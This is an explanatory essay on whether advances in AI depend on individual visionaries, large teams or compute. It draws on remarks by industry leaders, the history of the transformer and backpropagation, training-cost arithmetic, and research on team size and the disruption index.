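# Does AI progress depend on individual visionaries or on large teams?

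## What is the disagreement about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced quickly since the early 2010s, and the people who build and study it disagree about what drives its largest advances. Some credit a few unusually insightful researchers. Others credit large organisations, which turn rough ideas into working systems, and others think both matter less than *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. The argument is mostly about *frontier models*, which are among the most capable models at a given date, such as the latest from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The answer affects how companies spend money, since a company that believes in rare talent will pay for researchers and a company that believes in compute will buy chips. It also affects forecasts of who could build a very powerful system and whether that would require a large company.

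Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the bet on individuals in a CNBC interview in August 2025, when companies were competing fiercely for AI researchers. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reports him saying that employers were hoping that only "a handful of algorithmic ideas" remained on the way to superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at every intellectual task), and that a "medium-sized handful of people" could find them. He also said that the pool of capable people was "much bigger than people think", with many thousands whom companies could find and probably tens or hundreds of thousands in the world, and that some employers had simply gone after "a few shiny names". Altman had an interest in saying so, because Meta was trying to hire OpenAI's staff. But his remarks about the few and the many are compatible, because a few people may make the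 discoveries even if far more could have made them.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, holds the small-team view with fewer reservations. In No Priors' *Biohub* (2026), a podcast episode from June, he said that a very strong group of "a dozen or a couple dozen people" can make progress in AI, and that it does not take hundreds or thousands of researchers. Çıtak (2026), in *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs*, presented this as a claim about the whole field. Zuckerberg's wording was general, but he was answering a question about recruitment at Biohub, the nonprofit biology institute he founded with Priscilla Chan.

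Zuckerberg had already made a similar claim about Meta itself. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he told investors that many hundreds or thousands of people can usefully work on the systems behind Facebook, Instagram and their advertisements, because each person can test a change without understanding the whole. He thought frontier research needs "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head". The core lab Meta later assembled had about 50 members by that September, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*. On the investor call, Meta's finance chief also put the company's capital spending for the year at $66 billion to $72 billion, so "small" describes the number of researchers, not their resources. The games programmer John Carmack has gone further than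 Zuckerberg, arguing that one person could conceivably write the code for general AI.

Many scholars who study how groups solve problems see progress as collective. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that intellectual progress typically comes from large, intellectually diverse groups rather than from brilliant individuals working alone. They explain that people with different methods get stuck at different points, so one can carry on where another has stalled. For example, Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data revealed constraints on the structure of DNA, and James Watson and Francis Crick, who had other theoretical tools, developed these into the double helix. The paper is about how to organise teams of AI agents and takes most of its evidence from other sciences, so it bears only indirectly on AI laboratories. One of its cases could also be used to argue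 that progress depends on visionaries. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and research on a bacterial cause nearly disappeared. The field found the right answer because a few dissenters kept going.

Those who put compute first doubt that individual or collective cleverness makes much difference. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he still held the view he had written down in 2017 about the scaling hypothesis, the idea that models improve reliably with more compute and data. He said new techniques mostly don't "matter very much" compared with a few inputs: raw compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as models grow, and methods that keep the arithmetic stable. The last items on that list are human inventions,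 so his position leaves some room for ideas, though it implies that the field needs few of them.

### Three questions in one

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: who had an idea, who made it work at scale, and how much later the advance would have come without a particular person. The answers can be very different.

Suppose Ana, a doctoral student, finds a new way for a language model (a model that reads and writes text) to look back over a long document. In her tests, the method needs half the usual calculation. But a large company's chips do those calculations at a quarter of the normal speed, so training takes twice as long as before and nobody adopts the method. Ben, an engineer at the company, spends four months rewriting the program until it reaches normal speed, and thirty colleagues adapt the rest of the training system to it. Meanwhile, two other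 university groups independently find the same method and publish it three months after Ana.

Ana had the idea, and Ben and thirty colleagues made it work, though a historian who counted papers would credit only Ana. The world would have waited about three months longer without her. How long the company would have waited without Ben depends on how many other engineers could have done the rewriting. It might have lost only a few weeks if there were fifty of them, but it might have lost years if there were none, and then Ben would have been harder to replace than Ana.

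The same distinction separates Altman's two remarks. The "medium-sized handful" are the people who will have the ideas, and the hundreds of thousands are people who could have had them. If Altman is right about the larger number, losing any one researcher should delay progress only slightly, but only if enough of the others are working on the problem. Capable people who spend their careers in finance or physics do not reduce the delay. Zuckerberg's claim is about who does the research. It doesn't address whether a different couple of dozen people would have done as well, and it leaves out most of Ben's thirty colleagues.

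Ilya Sutskever is someone the visionary view would certainly credit. He is a co-author of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped set off the present boom in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), and of GPT-3, an early large language model. In an older interview, Patel asked him how long the deep learning revolution would have been delayed if he, his teacher Geoffrey Hinton and a few other pioneers had never been born. Sutskever answered, "Maybe like a year delayed?", and then allowed for a modest number of years at most. He reasoned that chips keep improving, so an experiment that demands expert programming on one generation of hardware becomes something people can tinker with a few years later. His answer deserves some weight because it weakens his own claim to credit, but it is still a guess, as he acknowledged, since nobody can rerun history.

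### From an idea to a finished model

Who "makes it work at scale" is hard to judge without knowing what the work consists of. A frontier model is a neural network: a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a great many adjustable numbers, the *parameters*, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets those numbers. For a language model, the training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and shifts every parameter slightly so as to reduce the error. The *optimizer* is the rule for that shift. In its simplest form it is

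new parameter = old parameter − η × g

where g, the gradient, is the rate at which the error rises as the parameter rises, and η is the size of the step. The optimizers that laboratories use also take earlier steps into account, and a better one reaches the same error with less training.

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, or *FLOP*: single additions or multiplications of numbers that may have a fractional part. A common estimate for training a language model is

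C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The six arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the network makes its prediction, and in about four more when the program works out the corrections. A network with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, in which case N counts only that part.)

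The process usually starts with a research scientist who proposes a change to the network's structure, the optimizer or the data. Laboratories prize *research taste* in these scientists, meaning skill in choosing which problems and experiments to pursue. When Patel asked Sutskever in November 2025 to describe his own taste, Sutskever said he looks for beauty, simplicity and the right kind of inspiration from the brain, and uses them to form a belief about how things have to work. Such a belief helps a researcher decide whether to continue after a failed experiment, because the result alone does not show whether the idea is wrong or the code has a bug. In the older interview with Patel, Sutskever had called new ideas a modest part of the work and said that understanding why a network behaved as it did was more important.

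Researchers then test the idea on small models, together with research engineers, the programmers who build and run the experiments. A full-size test of every idea would cost far too much. To estimate what will happen at full size, they fit a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. One simple version is

L = E + a × C^(−b)

where L is the error, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that make the curve fit the small runs. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes about 11 per cent of the error above the floor.

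Researchers use the same kind of curve to measure improvements. A method's *compute-equivalent gain* is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach it. Ana's method has a gain of 2. A promising paper is not conclusive, partly because a gain measured on small models may shrink or grow on large ones. Also, researchers use this kind of scaling law to forecast how well a model predicts the next word, and Sutskever told Patel that the link between that and reasoning is complicated.

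Data engineers collect text, code and images, remove duplicates and rubbish, and decide how much of each kind to use. Their choices affect what the model can do. Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time, recalled in the interview with Patel that GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text and handled other kinds of writing poorly. Models began to generalise when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a wide range of web pages.

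The model also has to run fast on real chips. *Systems engineers* work on this by writing low-level code or designing ways for many chips to work together. Most laboratories train on *GPUs* (graphics processing units), which manufacturers first developed for video games and which do thousands of simple calculations at once, or on similar chips such as Google's TPUs. A *kernel* is a small program that runs one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, directly on such a chip. Kernels are hard to write well because memory is slow. Sutskever explained to Patel that the processor could do several hundred operations in the time it takes to move one number to it from memory. A good kernel therefore fetches each number as rarely as possible and uses it many times while it is near the processor.

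*Utilisation* measures how well this succeeds: it is the share of a chip's theoretical maximum speed that a program achieves. Training time follows from it directly:

time = C ÷ (number of chips × maximum speed of each × utilisation)

Training the network above takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On 10,000 GPUs that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run lasts about 17 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Ana's method halves the compute, but a poor kernel cuts utilisation to 10 per cent, so the run lasts about 35 days. Once Ben has brought utilisation back to 40 per cent, it lasts about nine days. Ana's method therefore saves the company time and money only after Ben's work.

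Making ten thousand chips train one model takes several kinds of specialists. A frontier model is too big for the memory of a single GPU, so systems engineers divide the model and its data among the chips of a training cluster and have the chips exchange results at every step. Slow connections leave expensive processors idle, and a single broken part can stop the whole run. Network specialists, data-centre staff and electrical engineers keep the cluster connected, cool and supplied with power. When Zuckerberg told investors about the group Meta was assembling for frontier work, he named infrastructure and data engineers as well as researchers, so even a champion of small teams does not expect researchers to do all this alone.

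The main run, or *pre-training*, then takes weeks or months. Researchers and engineers watch the error curve in shifts, restart the run from a saved copy when hardware fails, and decide what to do if the error suddenly jumps. A bad decision may waste much of a laboratory's compute, and people who have made such decisions before are hard to find.

Pre-training yields a model that continues text. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant or an agent that can carry out tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training program strengthens whatever led to a good result. A computer can often check the result in mathematics and programming, but for advice or prose the reward has to come from human judgements or from another model that imitates them. Software engineers build the practice tasks, specialists in law, medicine and other subjects write problems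 and grade answers, and testers look for dangerous or unreliable behaviour before release. Amodei told Patel that performance in this phase rises with the logarithm of training time, much as it does with compute in pre-training, so each tenfold increase brings a roughly equal improvement. He also said that AI models were by then writing 90 per cent of the lines of code at Anthropic. People in many of these jobs increasingly direct a model and check what it produces.

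## How many people made the main advances, and would they have come anyway?

The papers that introduced the most influential ideas in deep learning have few authors. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known account of *backpropagation*, the procedure that calculates how to correct every parameter during training. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced *attention*, which lets a network give more weight to the words most relevant to the one it is producing. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper on the *transformer*, the attention-based network design that most language models still use.

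Reports on finished systems name far more people, and the GPT series shows the change within one company. The reference list of *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives four authors for the GPT-1 paper and six for GPT-2. The GPT-3 paper had 31. For GPT-4, OpenAI printed credits by team and role, with well over 200 names. Meta listed 533 contributors to its Llama 3 models in 2024, according to Language Log's *AI Hyperauthorship*. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) has 3,295 authors, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers a family of Google models that anyone can download, has 300 authors, about 75 of them core contributors.

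Some papers present a new idea and a finished system together. The paper on AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, had 34 authors, 19 of whom declared equal contributions. Two of the 34, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

| Work | Year | What the paper presents | People named |
|---|---|---|---|
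| Backpropagation | 1986 | Idea | 3 |
| Attention | 2014 | Idea | 3 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Idea | 8 |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | Idea and small model | 4 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Model | 6 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Model | 31 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2021 | Idea and finished system | 34 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Finished system | Over 200 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Finished system | 533 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | Several finished systems | 3,295 |
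| Gemma 4 | 2026 | Several finished systems | 300 |

The Gemini 2.5 report has about 400 times as many authors as "Attention Is All You Need," the paper that introduced the transformer. "Attention Is All You Need" presented a design and tested it mainly on translation. The Gemini report covers four models that Google sells to the public, along with their safety tests, so the difference in author counts doesn't mean that a good idea now takes 400 times as many people.

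The GPT-4 credits show more clearly what the additional people do. In the pre-training section, OpenAI listed 15 people under optimisation and architecture, the work closest to inventing a new network. It listed 36 under data and 24 under "training run babysitting", which means watching the main run and keeping it going. Phil Tillet is the only person listed under kernels for long documents. Other lists cover legal work, pricing and communications, and OpenAI ended by thanking all its other staff, including recruiters and executive assistants. Many people appear on several lists, so adding the lists together would count them more than once.

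These counts overstate how many people an advance needed, because companies list people who worked on a project for only a fraction of its duration. Meta's core contributors to Llama 3 had worked on it for at least two-thirds of the project, but the other 311 people listed qualified with as little as a fifth. If those shares mean full-time work, the 533 people listed were the equivalent of 210 to 430 people working full-time throughout. The order of names may not show who contributed most, either. The machine-learning researcher David Ha noticed that the initials of the first 43 Gemini authors spelled out a joke about the model.

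Counting names can also hide one person's large contribution. Alec Radford was the first author of both the GPT-1 and GPT-2 papers, but the GPT-4 credits list him as one of 36 people under data and one of seven under architecture research for vision. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote both earlier papers, is listed with Sam Altman under "additional contributions". Short author lists can make too few people seem responsible, because they leave out everyone whose earlier ideas, software and chips the authors used. "Attention Is All You Need", the transformer paper, is a good example because it lists what each author did.

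### How eight people made the transformer

Before 2017, the best translation systems were recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. The network cannot start on the fiftieth word until it has finished the forty-ninth, so most of a GPU sits idle. Attention began as an addition to these networks. SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho* describes how Bahdanau, then an intern in Montreal, arrived one morning with the idea and explained it step by step on paper. Cho, who had known nothing about machine translation until Bengio suggested the problem, immediately sensed that it would work.

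Attention is a weighted average. The network gives each word three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with every word's key, turns the results into weights, and mixes the values in those proportions. The version in Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, is

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) × V

where Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. The calculation consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, and it handles every word at the same time.

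Google researchers had used attention without a recurrent network before the transformer paper. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016) describes a program that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The program set a record on a standard test with almost ten times fewer parameters than earlier systems, and its calculations could run in parallel. Jakob Uszkoreit was one of the paper's four authors. In a footnote to the transformer paper, Vaswani and colleagues credit Uszkoreit with proposing that self-attention (attention among the words of a single text) replace recurrent networks, and with starting the effort to test this.

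The same footnote lists who did the rest of the work. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and programmed the first transformers. Noam Shazeer proposed dividing by √d, which keeps the weights from becoming so lopsided that the network stops learning. He also proposed running several attention calculations side by side, so that each can pick up a different relationship between words, and a way of marking word order that needs no extra parameters. Niki Parmar built and tested many variants. Llion Jones wrote the first codebase and tried further variants, and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent "countless long days" on its replacement, which improved the results and greatly sped up the research. So one person made the original proposal, a few others worked out a specific design, and at least two contributed mainly as engineers.

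Later accounts suggest that these people wanted different things. In *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT* (Dawson, 2023), Vaswani said he had been looking for a universal model that could combine every kind of information, as the brain does. Shazeer was interested in hardware. In The Batch's *AI Transformed*, he recalled being frustrated with recurrent networks because a chip could spend 99 per cent of its time fetching parameters from memory. He joined after hearing colleagues in the hallway talk about replacing these networks with attention.

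The authors didn't foresee everything, either. At an event that the chip maker NVIDIA held for seven of them, Jones said that the team had begun removing parts of the model, expecting its results to get worse, and was surprised when they improved. That was how they realised that attention mattered most, which gave the paper its title. They needed an experiment, and somebody's code to run it on, to show how good Uszkoreit's idea was.

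"Attention Is All You Need" states that its authors contributed equally and lists them in random order, but Dawson calls Vaswani the first author and NVIDIA calls him the lead author. Dawson also quotes a former supervisor, Liang Huang, who remembered Vaswani as a "visionary" who built his own GPU workstation when few language researchers saw the need. Huang's recollection is evidence of Vaswani's early conviction, though he gave it to Vaswani's old university after the transformer had become famous.

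Much of the transformer's design came from earlier work. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that existing dot-product attention was identical to theirs apart from the division by √d. They also used other groups' methods for keeping deep networks trainable, and they named three rival designs, ByteNet, ConvS2S and the Extended Neural GPU, that also tried to avoid word-by-word processing. In ByteNet and ConvS2S, linking two words took more steps the further apart they were, whereas the transformer links any two in a fixed number. With that many people working on the same problem, some fast parallel network would very probably have replaced recurrent ones by the end of the decade. It is less certain that it would have been as simple as the transformer or worked as well when companies made it thousands of times larger.

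### The argument from multiple discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton thought this sort of rivalry was normal in science. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 cases of *multiple discovery*, in which two or more people made the same finding independently. Merton reported in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that 179 of the cases had two discoverers, 51 had three, and a few had as many as nine. He argued that once a field has the necessary knowledge and tools, and enough people are paying attention to a problem, somebody will solve it. He thought many apparently solitary discoveries fit the pattern too, because rivals abandon their work when they see that someone else has published.

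That last step makes the theory hard to test, since any discovery with no known rival can be counted as one whose rivals gave up. Merton still allowed for genius, because he thought it would take many other scientists to replace a great one. The physicist Lord Kelvin, for example, took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, and it took some 30 other scientists, several of them famous, to duplicate them.

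An obvious objection is that two people can make the same discovery years apart, and those years matter. A simple model shows how much. Suppose several groups are working on a problem, and each has a steady yearly rate r of solving it, independent of the others. The average wait for the first solution is

wait = 1 ÷ (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

If ten groups are working on a problem and each would need ten years on average alone, the first solution takes one year on average. Removing one group delays it by about six weeks. With only two such groups, the average wait is five years, and losing one adds another five. If one group among ten is nine times as productive as each of the others, removing it delays the solution by nearly seven months. How replaceable a group is therefore depends on how many others are seriously trying and how much better the best one is. We can learn something about the number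 of rivals by counting past cases where several groups made the same discovery independently, but much less about the delay.

Backpropagation had plenty of discoverers. To correct a parameter, a training program needs its gradient. It could find the gradients by nudging each parameter in turn and rerunning the network, but a network with 100 billion parameters would need 100 billion runs for a single correction. Backpropagation needs one run forwards and one sweep backwards. If a parameter w affects a signal h inside the network, and h affects the error E, then the gradient for w is

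dE/dw = dE/dh × dh/dw

Backpropagation starts with the error at the output and works back layer by layer, reusing at each layer what was calculated for the layer above. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described the general method in his 1970 master's thesis. Paul Werbos discussed it in his 1974 doctoral thesis and later applied it to neural networks. Yann LeCun and David Parker each described a version in 1985, a year before Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published theirs in *Nature*.

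Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, which revived the question of who deserves the credit. *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize misses the point* (Wadhwa, 2024) reports that Jürgen Schmidhuber, another longtime neural network researcher, complained that the prize overlooked Werbos and the Japanese researcher Shun-ichi Amari. Wadhwa thought both Hinton and the earlier pioneers deserved recognition, and concluded that inventing an idea matters less than refining it and making it work at scale.

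Part of this dispute concerns work other than backpropagation. The Nobel committee's case for Hinton centred on the Boltzmann machine, a network that draws on statistical physics, and Amari's 1972 model is closer to Hopfield's work than to backpropagation. Hinton has not claimed to have invented backpropagation. He told the writer Martin Ford, in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), that others had found it earlier and that the basic idea in the 1986 paper was Rumelhart's. He saw his own main contribution as showing that backpropagation could make a network learn useful internal representations.

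So backpropagation would certainly have existed without any one of these people. But sixteen years passed between Linnainmaa's thesis and the *Nature* paper, and for most of that time the method did very little for neural networks. Convincing demonstrations were scarce, and so were people willing to keep working on an unfashionable approach. Even these may have mattered less than they seem to. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), which draws on interviews with researchers and officials and an analysis of the field's history up to 2021, argues that deep learning won because it gained more than other methods did from large datasets and faster computers, not because of any major intellectual advance. That supports Sutskever's guess that the pioneers brought the revolution forward by only a few years. It does not show that there would have been no delay without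 them, because somebody still had to try the old method on the new machines.

### Reasoning models: discovery or imitation?

A more recent case looks at first like a clear multiple discovery. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a *reasoning model*, which is trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of working before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1's results improved with more training and more time spent on each answer, but it did not publish the training recipe or the full chains of working. Four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on mathematics. The same day, another Chinese company, Moonshot, described a similar model, Kimi k1.5.

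DeepSeek published its method. In one experiment, it rewarded a pre-trained model for little more than correct final answers. The share of problems the model solved at the first attempt on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The model also began to write longer solutions and check its own steps, although no one had given it examples of this.

These results were not independent in Merton's sense, because DeepSeek and Moonshot knew about o1. OpenAI had given its competitors the most valuable information, that the approach worked and was worth a lot of compute. A laboratory that knows this can keep going after failed experiments that would otherwise have made it give up. But DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1, and was already applying it to mathematics, in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use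 o1. The case shows that OpenAI's lead was easy to close, and suggests that reasoning models would have come fairly soon without OpenAI, perhaps a year or so later.

DeepSeek's R1 is weaker evidence about individuals. DeepSeek named about 200 people in its report on the model, 18 of them as core contributors, so the alternative to OpenAI's researchers was another strong organisation with a large model ready to train. A lone researcher with the same idea would have had no model that large to try it on.

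### What happens when leading scientists disappear

Economists have studied replaceability more directly, by looking at scientists who suddenly died or lost their posts. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, examined 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. It compared their co-authors with similar researchers whose eminent collaborators had lived. After the death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The loss was greatest for co-authors who worked on similar topics, and physical closeness mattered less. This suggests that the eminent scientists had been supplying ideas that their collaborators could not easily get elsewhere.

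In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin followed the research areas of 452 star life scientists who died early. The stars' collaborators published much less in those areas afterwards, but papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by about 8.6 per cent relative to comparable areas. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. The economists concluded that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leader who is still alive. A star can evidently hold back alternatives even when close colleagues would find that person hard to replace.

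Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger loss. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities, including 13 to 18 per cent of physicists, chemists and mathematicians. Some departments lost many people and others none, for reasons unrelated to how promising their research was, so Waldinger could compare them. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he found no sign that the scientists who stayed became less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department, even excellent ones.

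The departments did suffer. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared the dismissals with wartime bomb damage to university buildings. Losing a tenth of its scientists cut a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments typically differ), and the effect was still visible in 1980. Losing a tenth of its buildings cut output by only about 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered after the war. Losing star scientists did the most damage, partly because departments then hired weaker people.

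In AI, losing a leading researcher probably hurts a laboratory more than it hurts the field. Many of the scientists whom Germany expelled carried on abroad, so Germany lost more than science did. Seven years after the transformer paper, its authors had likewise spread across the industry, most of them as founders of their own companies, and their idea had been available to everyone since the day they published it. But these studies measured papers and citations in fields where a small laboratory can do important work. They cannot show how long a particular breakthrough would have taken without a particular person, and an average over hundreds of eminent scientists could easily hide one or two who were irreplaceable. The study of early deaths also suggests that leading researchers may draw everyone towards their own approach, as Koch and Peterson think deep learning has done to the rest of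 AI. Without them, the field might have moved in a different direction, and not necessarily more slowly.

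## Do small teams make the breakthroughs and large teams develop them?

A handful of people wrote each of the landmark AI papers that introduced ideas, while the reports on finished systems list hundreds of authors, which suggests a division of labour. A well-known study by Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, appeared to find the same pattern throughout science and technology. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 and concluded that small teams tend to disrupt a field with new ideas, while large teams tend to develop existing ones. Other researchers have since disputed this, mostly over how to measure disruption.

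### How the disruption index works

Wu, Wang and Evans used the *disruption index*, a score between −1 and +1 that Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had proposed in 2017. When a paper replaces earlier work, later researchers should cite the new paper and stop citing what it built on. When a paper extends earlier work, they should cite both. The formula is

D = (N_F − N_B) ÷ (N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. N_B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references. N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

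Suppose the counts for a paper are 6, 4 and 10. Its score is (6 − 4) ÷ 20, or 0.1, which is mildly disruptive. Now suppose its authors had listed more of the earlier work in their field. The same ten papers cite it, but two of them also cite one of the added references, so the first two counts become 4 and 6. More papers also cite only the references, so N_R rises to 30. The score is now (4 − 6) ÷ 40, or −0.05. The paper has moved from disruptive to developing, although its findings and the papers that cite it are the same.

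The index is not meant to measure importance. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), an early version of the study, compares two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. The first introduced a theory called self-organised criticality, and most researchers who cited it did not cite its references. The second reported a sodium Bose-Einstein condensate, a state in which very cold atoms behave as one, and researchers almost always cited it together with the work that led up to it. The second paper has a strongly negative score, but it helped Wolfgang Ketterle win a Nobel Prize.

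### What the 2019 study found

In the early version, which covered about 50 million works, solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper among the most-cited 5 per cent, but 72 per cent more likely to write one among the most disruptive 5 per cent. Small teams drew on older and less popular work than large teams, which built on recent successes. When Wu and colleagues compared each scientist's small-team papers with the same scientist's large-team papers, about two-thirds of the effect remained, so differences between the people who choose small and large teams don't fully explain it.

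Evans thought incentives were part of the reason. He told Physics World that small teams can't compete with large ones at building on previous work, so they have more to gain from trying something that might overturn it. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, he compared the output of big teams to "blockbuster sequels".

Keeping a team small may not be enough to make it disruptive. In the early version of their paper, Wu and colleagues also found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers that acknowledged funding from several major government agencies. They suggested that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, or that teams feel obliged to follow the plan that was funded. If they are right, a small laboratory inside a large company may behave like a large team when its managers expect specific results by a set date.

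### The dispute over reference lists

The raw pattern is easy to reproduce. *SciSciNet*, a public database for research on science, shows it again in 48.6 million publications. It is unclear whether the pattern reflects what teams discover or how they cite.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts*, argued that scores fall over time for reasons unrelated to originality. Reference lists have grown much longer. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Longer lists raise N_R, which appears only in the formula's denominator, so they push scores towards zero. Teams grew over the same decades, so researchers who don't fully separate the two trends could mistake the effect of longer lists for an effect of team size.

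To test this, Petersen and colleagues compared 18,644 articles that the journal *PNAS* published between 2011 and 2015. Some appeared in its ordinary format, with 41 references on average, and others in a longer online format, with 57. The longer articles had scores slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference. This is good evidence that longer reference lists bring scores closer to zero. But Petersen and colleagues did not consider whether each score was positive or negative, so their comparison does not show that long lists make disruptive papers look like developing ones.

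Petersen and colleagues also objected to the 2019 study's use of percentile ranks. Most disruption scores are so close to zero that a tiny change can move a paper past millions of others. The 2001 paper on the human genome, for example, scored −0.017, which put it in the bottom 6 per cent. When they used the scores themselves for 7.8 million articles, and allowed for the number of citations and references, disruption rose slightly with team size. The difference between a team of 2 and a team of 25 was 0.09 standard deviations, which they regarded as noise.

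In reply, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) pointed out in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that Petersen's group had counted citations only from the first five years after publication. They reproduced the rising slope with a five-year window, but when they applied the same model to older papers with a longer record, the slope turned negative at about ten years. They saw the same change when they scored 676,831 papers from 2005 after five years and again after twenty, so it did not come from comparing different sets of papers. Their explanation was that small teams' work often takes a decade or more to attract attention.

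Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to find out which choices produced the disagreement. They ran the rival models on the same 108,322 papers, mostly from biology and medicine. In one model disruption fell as team size grew, and in the other it rose. They then ran 320 combinations of the disputed choices, of which 222 showed a statistically significant fall and 38 a significant rise. After they removed the models they considered weakest, 58 of the remaining 60 showed a significant fall and none showed a significant rise. However, longer citation windows moved the results slightly in favour of large teams, the opposite of what Lin, Li and Wu had found.

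The effect was also very small. On average, the 60 models predicted that a team of seven would score about 5 per cent of a standard deviation below a team of two. The gap between a typical author and one in the most disruptive tenth was about 30 per cent of a standard deviation. That figure is probably too high, because the sample had only about three papers per author, so some people will have looked unusually disruptive by luck. Even so, it suggests that who is on a team matters more than its size.

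### Huang and Xie reverse the slope

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, October 2026) makes the strongest case yet against the 2019 result. It begins with the finding that Nobel Prize-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same fields and decades. A few huge collaborations can raise an average like that, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that large teams rarely make breakthroughs.

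Huang and Xie examined 47 million papers and found that the average disruption score fell steeply as the number of references in a paper rose to about 30, then levelled off near zero. To see how much of this fall came from the way the score is calculated, they shuffled the citations between papers at random while keeping the number that each paper gave and received almost unchanged. The shuffled network contained no information about which papers were disruptive, yet about 85 per cent of the fall remained.

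They then deleted references at random from papers by two or more authors until the reference lists had the same spread of lengths as those in single-author papers, and recalculated every score. Disruption now rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years, for thirty or without limit. A short citation window therefore cannot explain the result. Their main test used papers from before 1990, and later papers gave similar results.

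Random deletion may correct too much, though. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference*, argue that the score mainly reflects whether a paper displaces the most cited work in its reference list. Random deletion will often remove that work, which an author writing a short list would probably keep. Later papers that cited both works may then seem to cite only the new one. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors remain, and they present it as a check on the index, not as proof that larger teams cause more disruption. In Huang and Xie's data, larger teams also did not always cite more. Among papers with at least five references, solo authors had the longest lists on average in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s.

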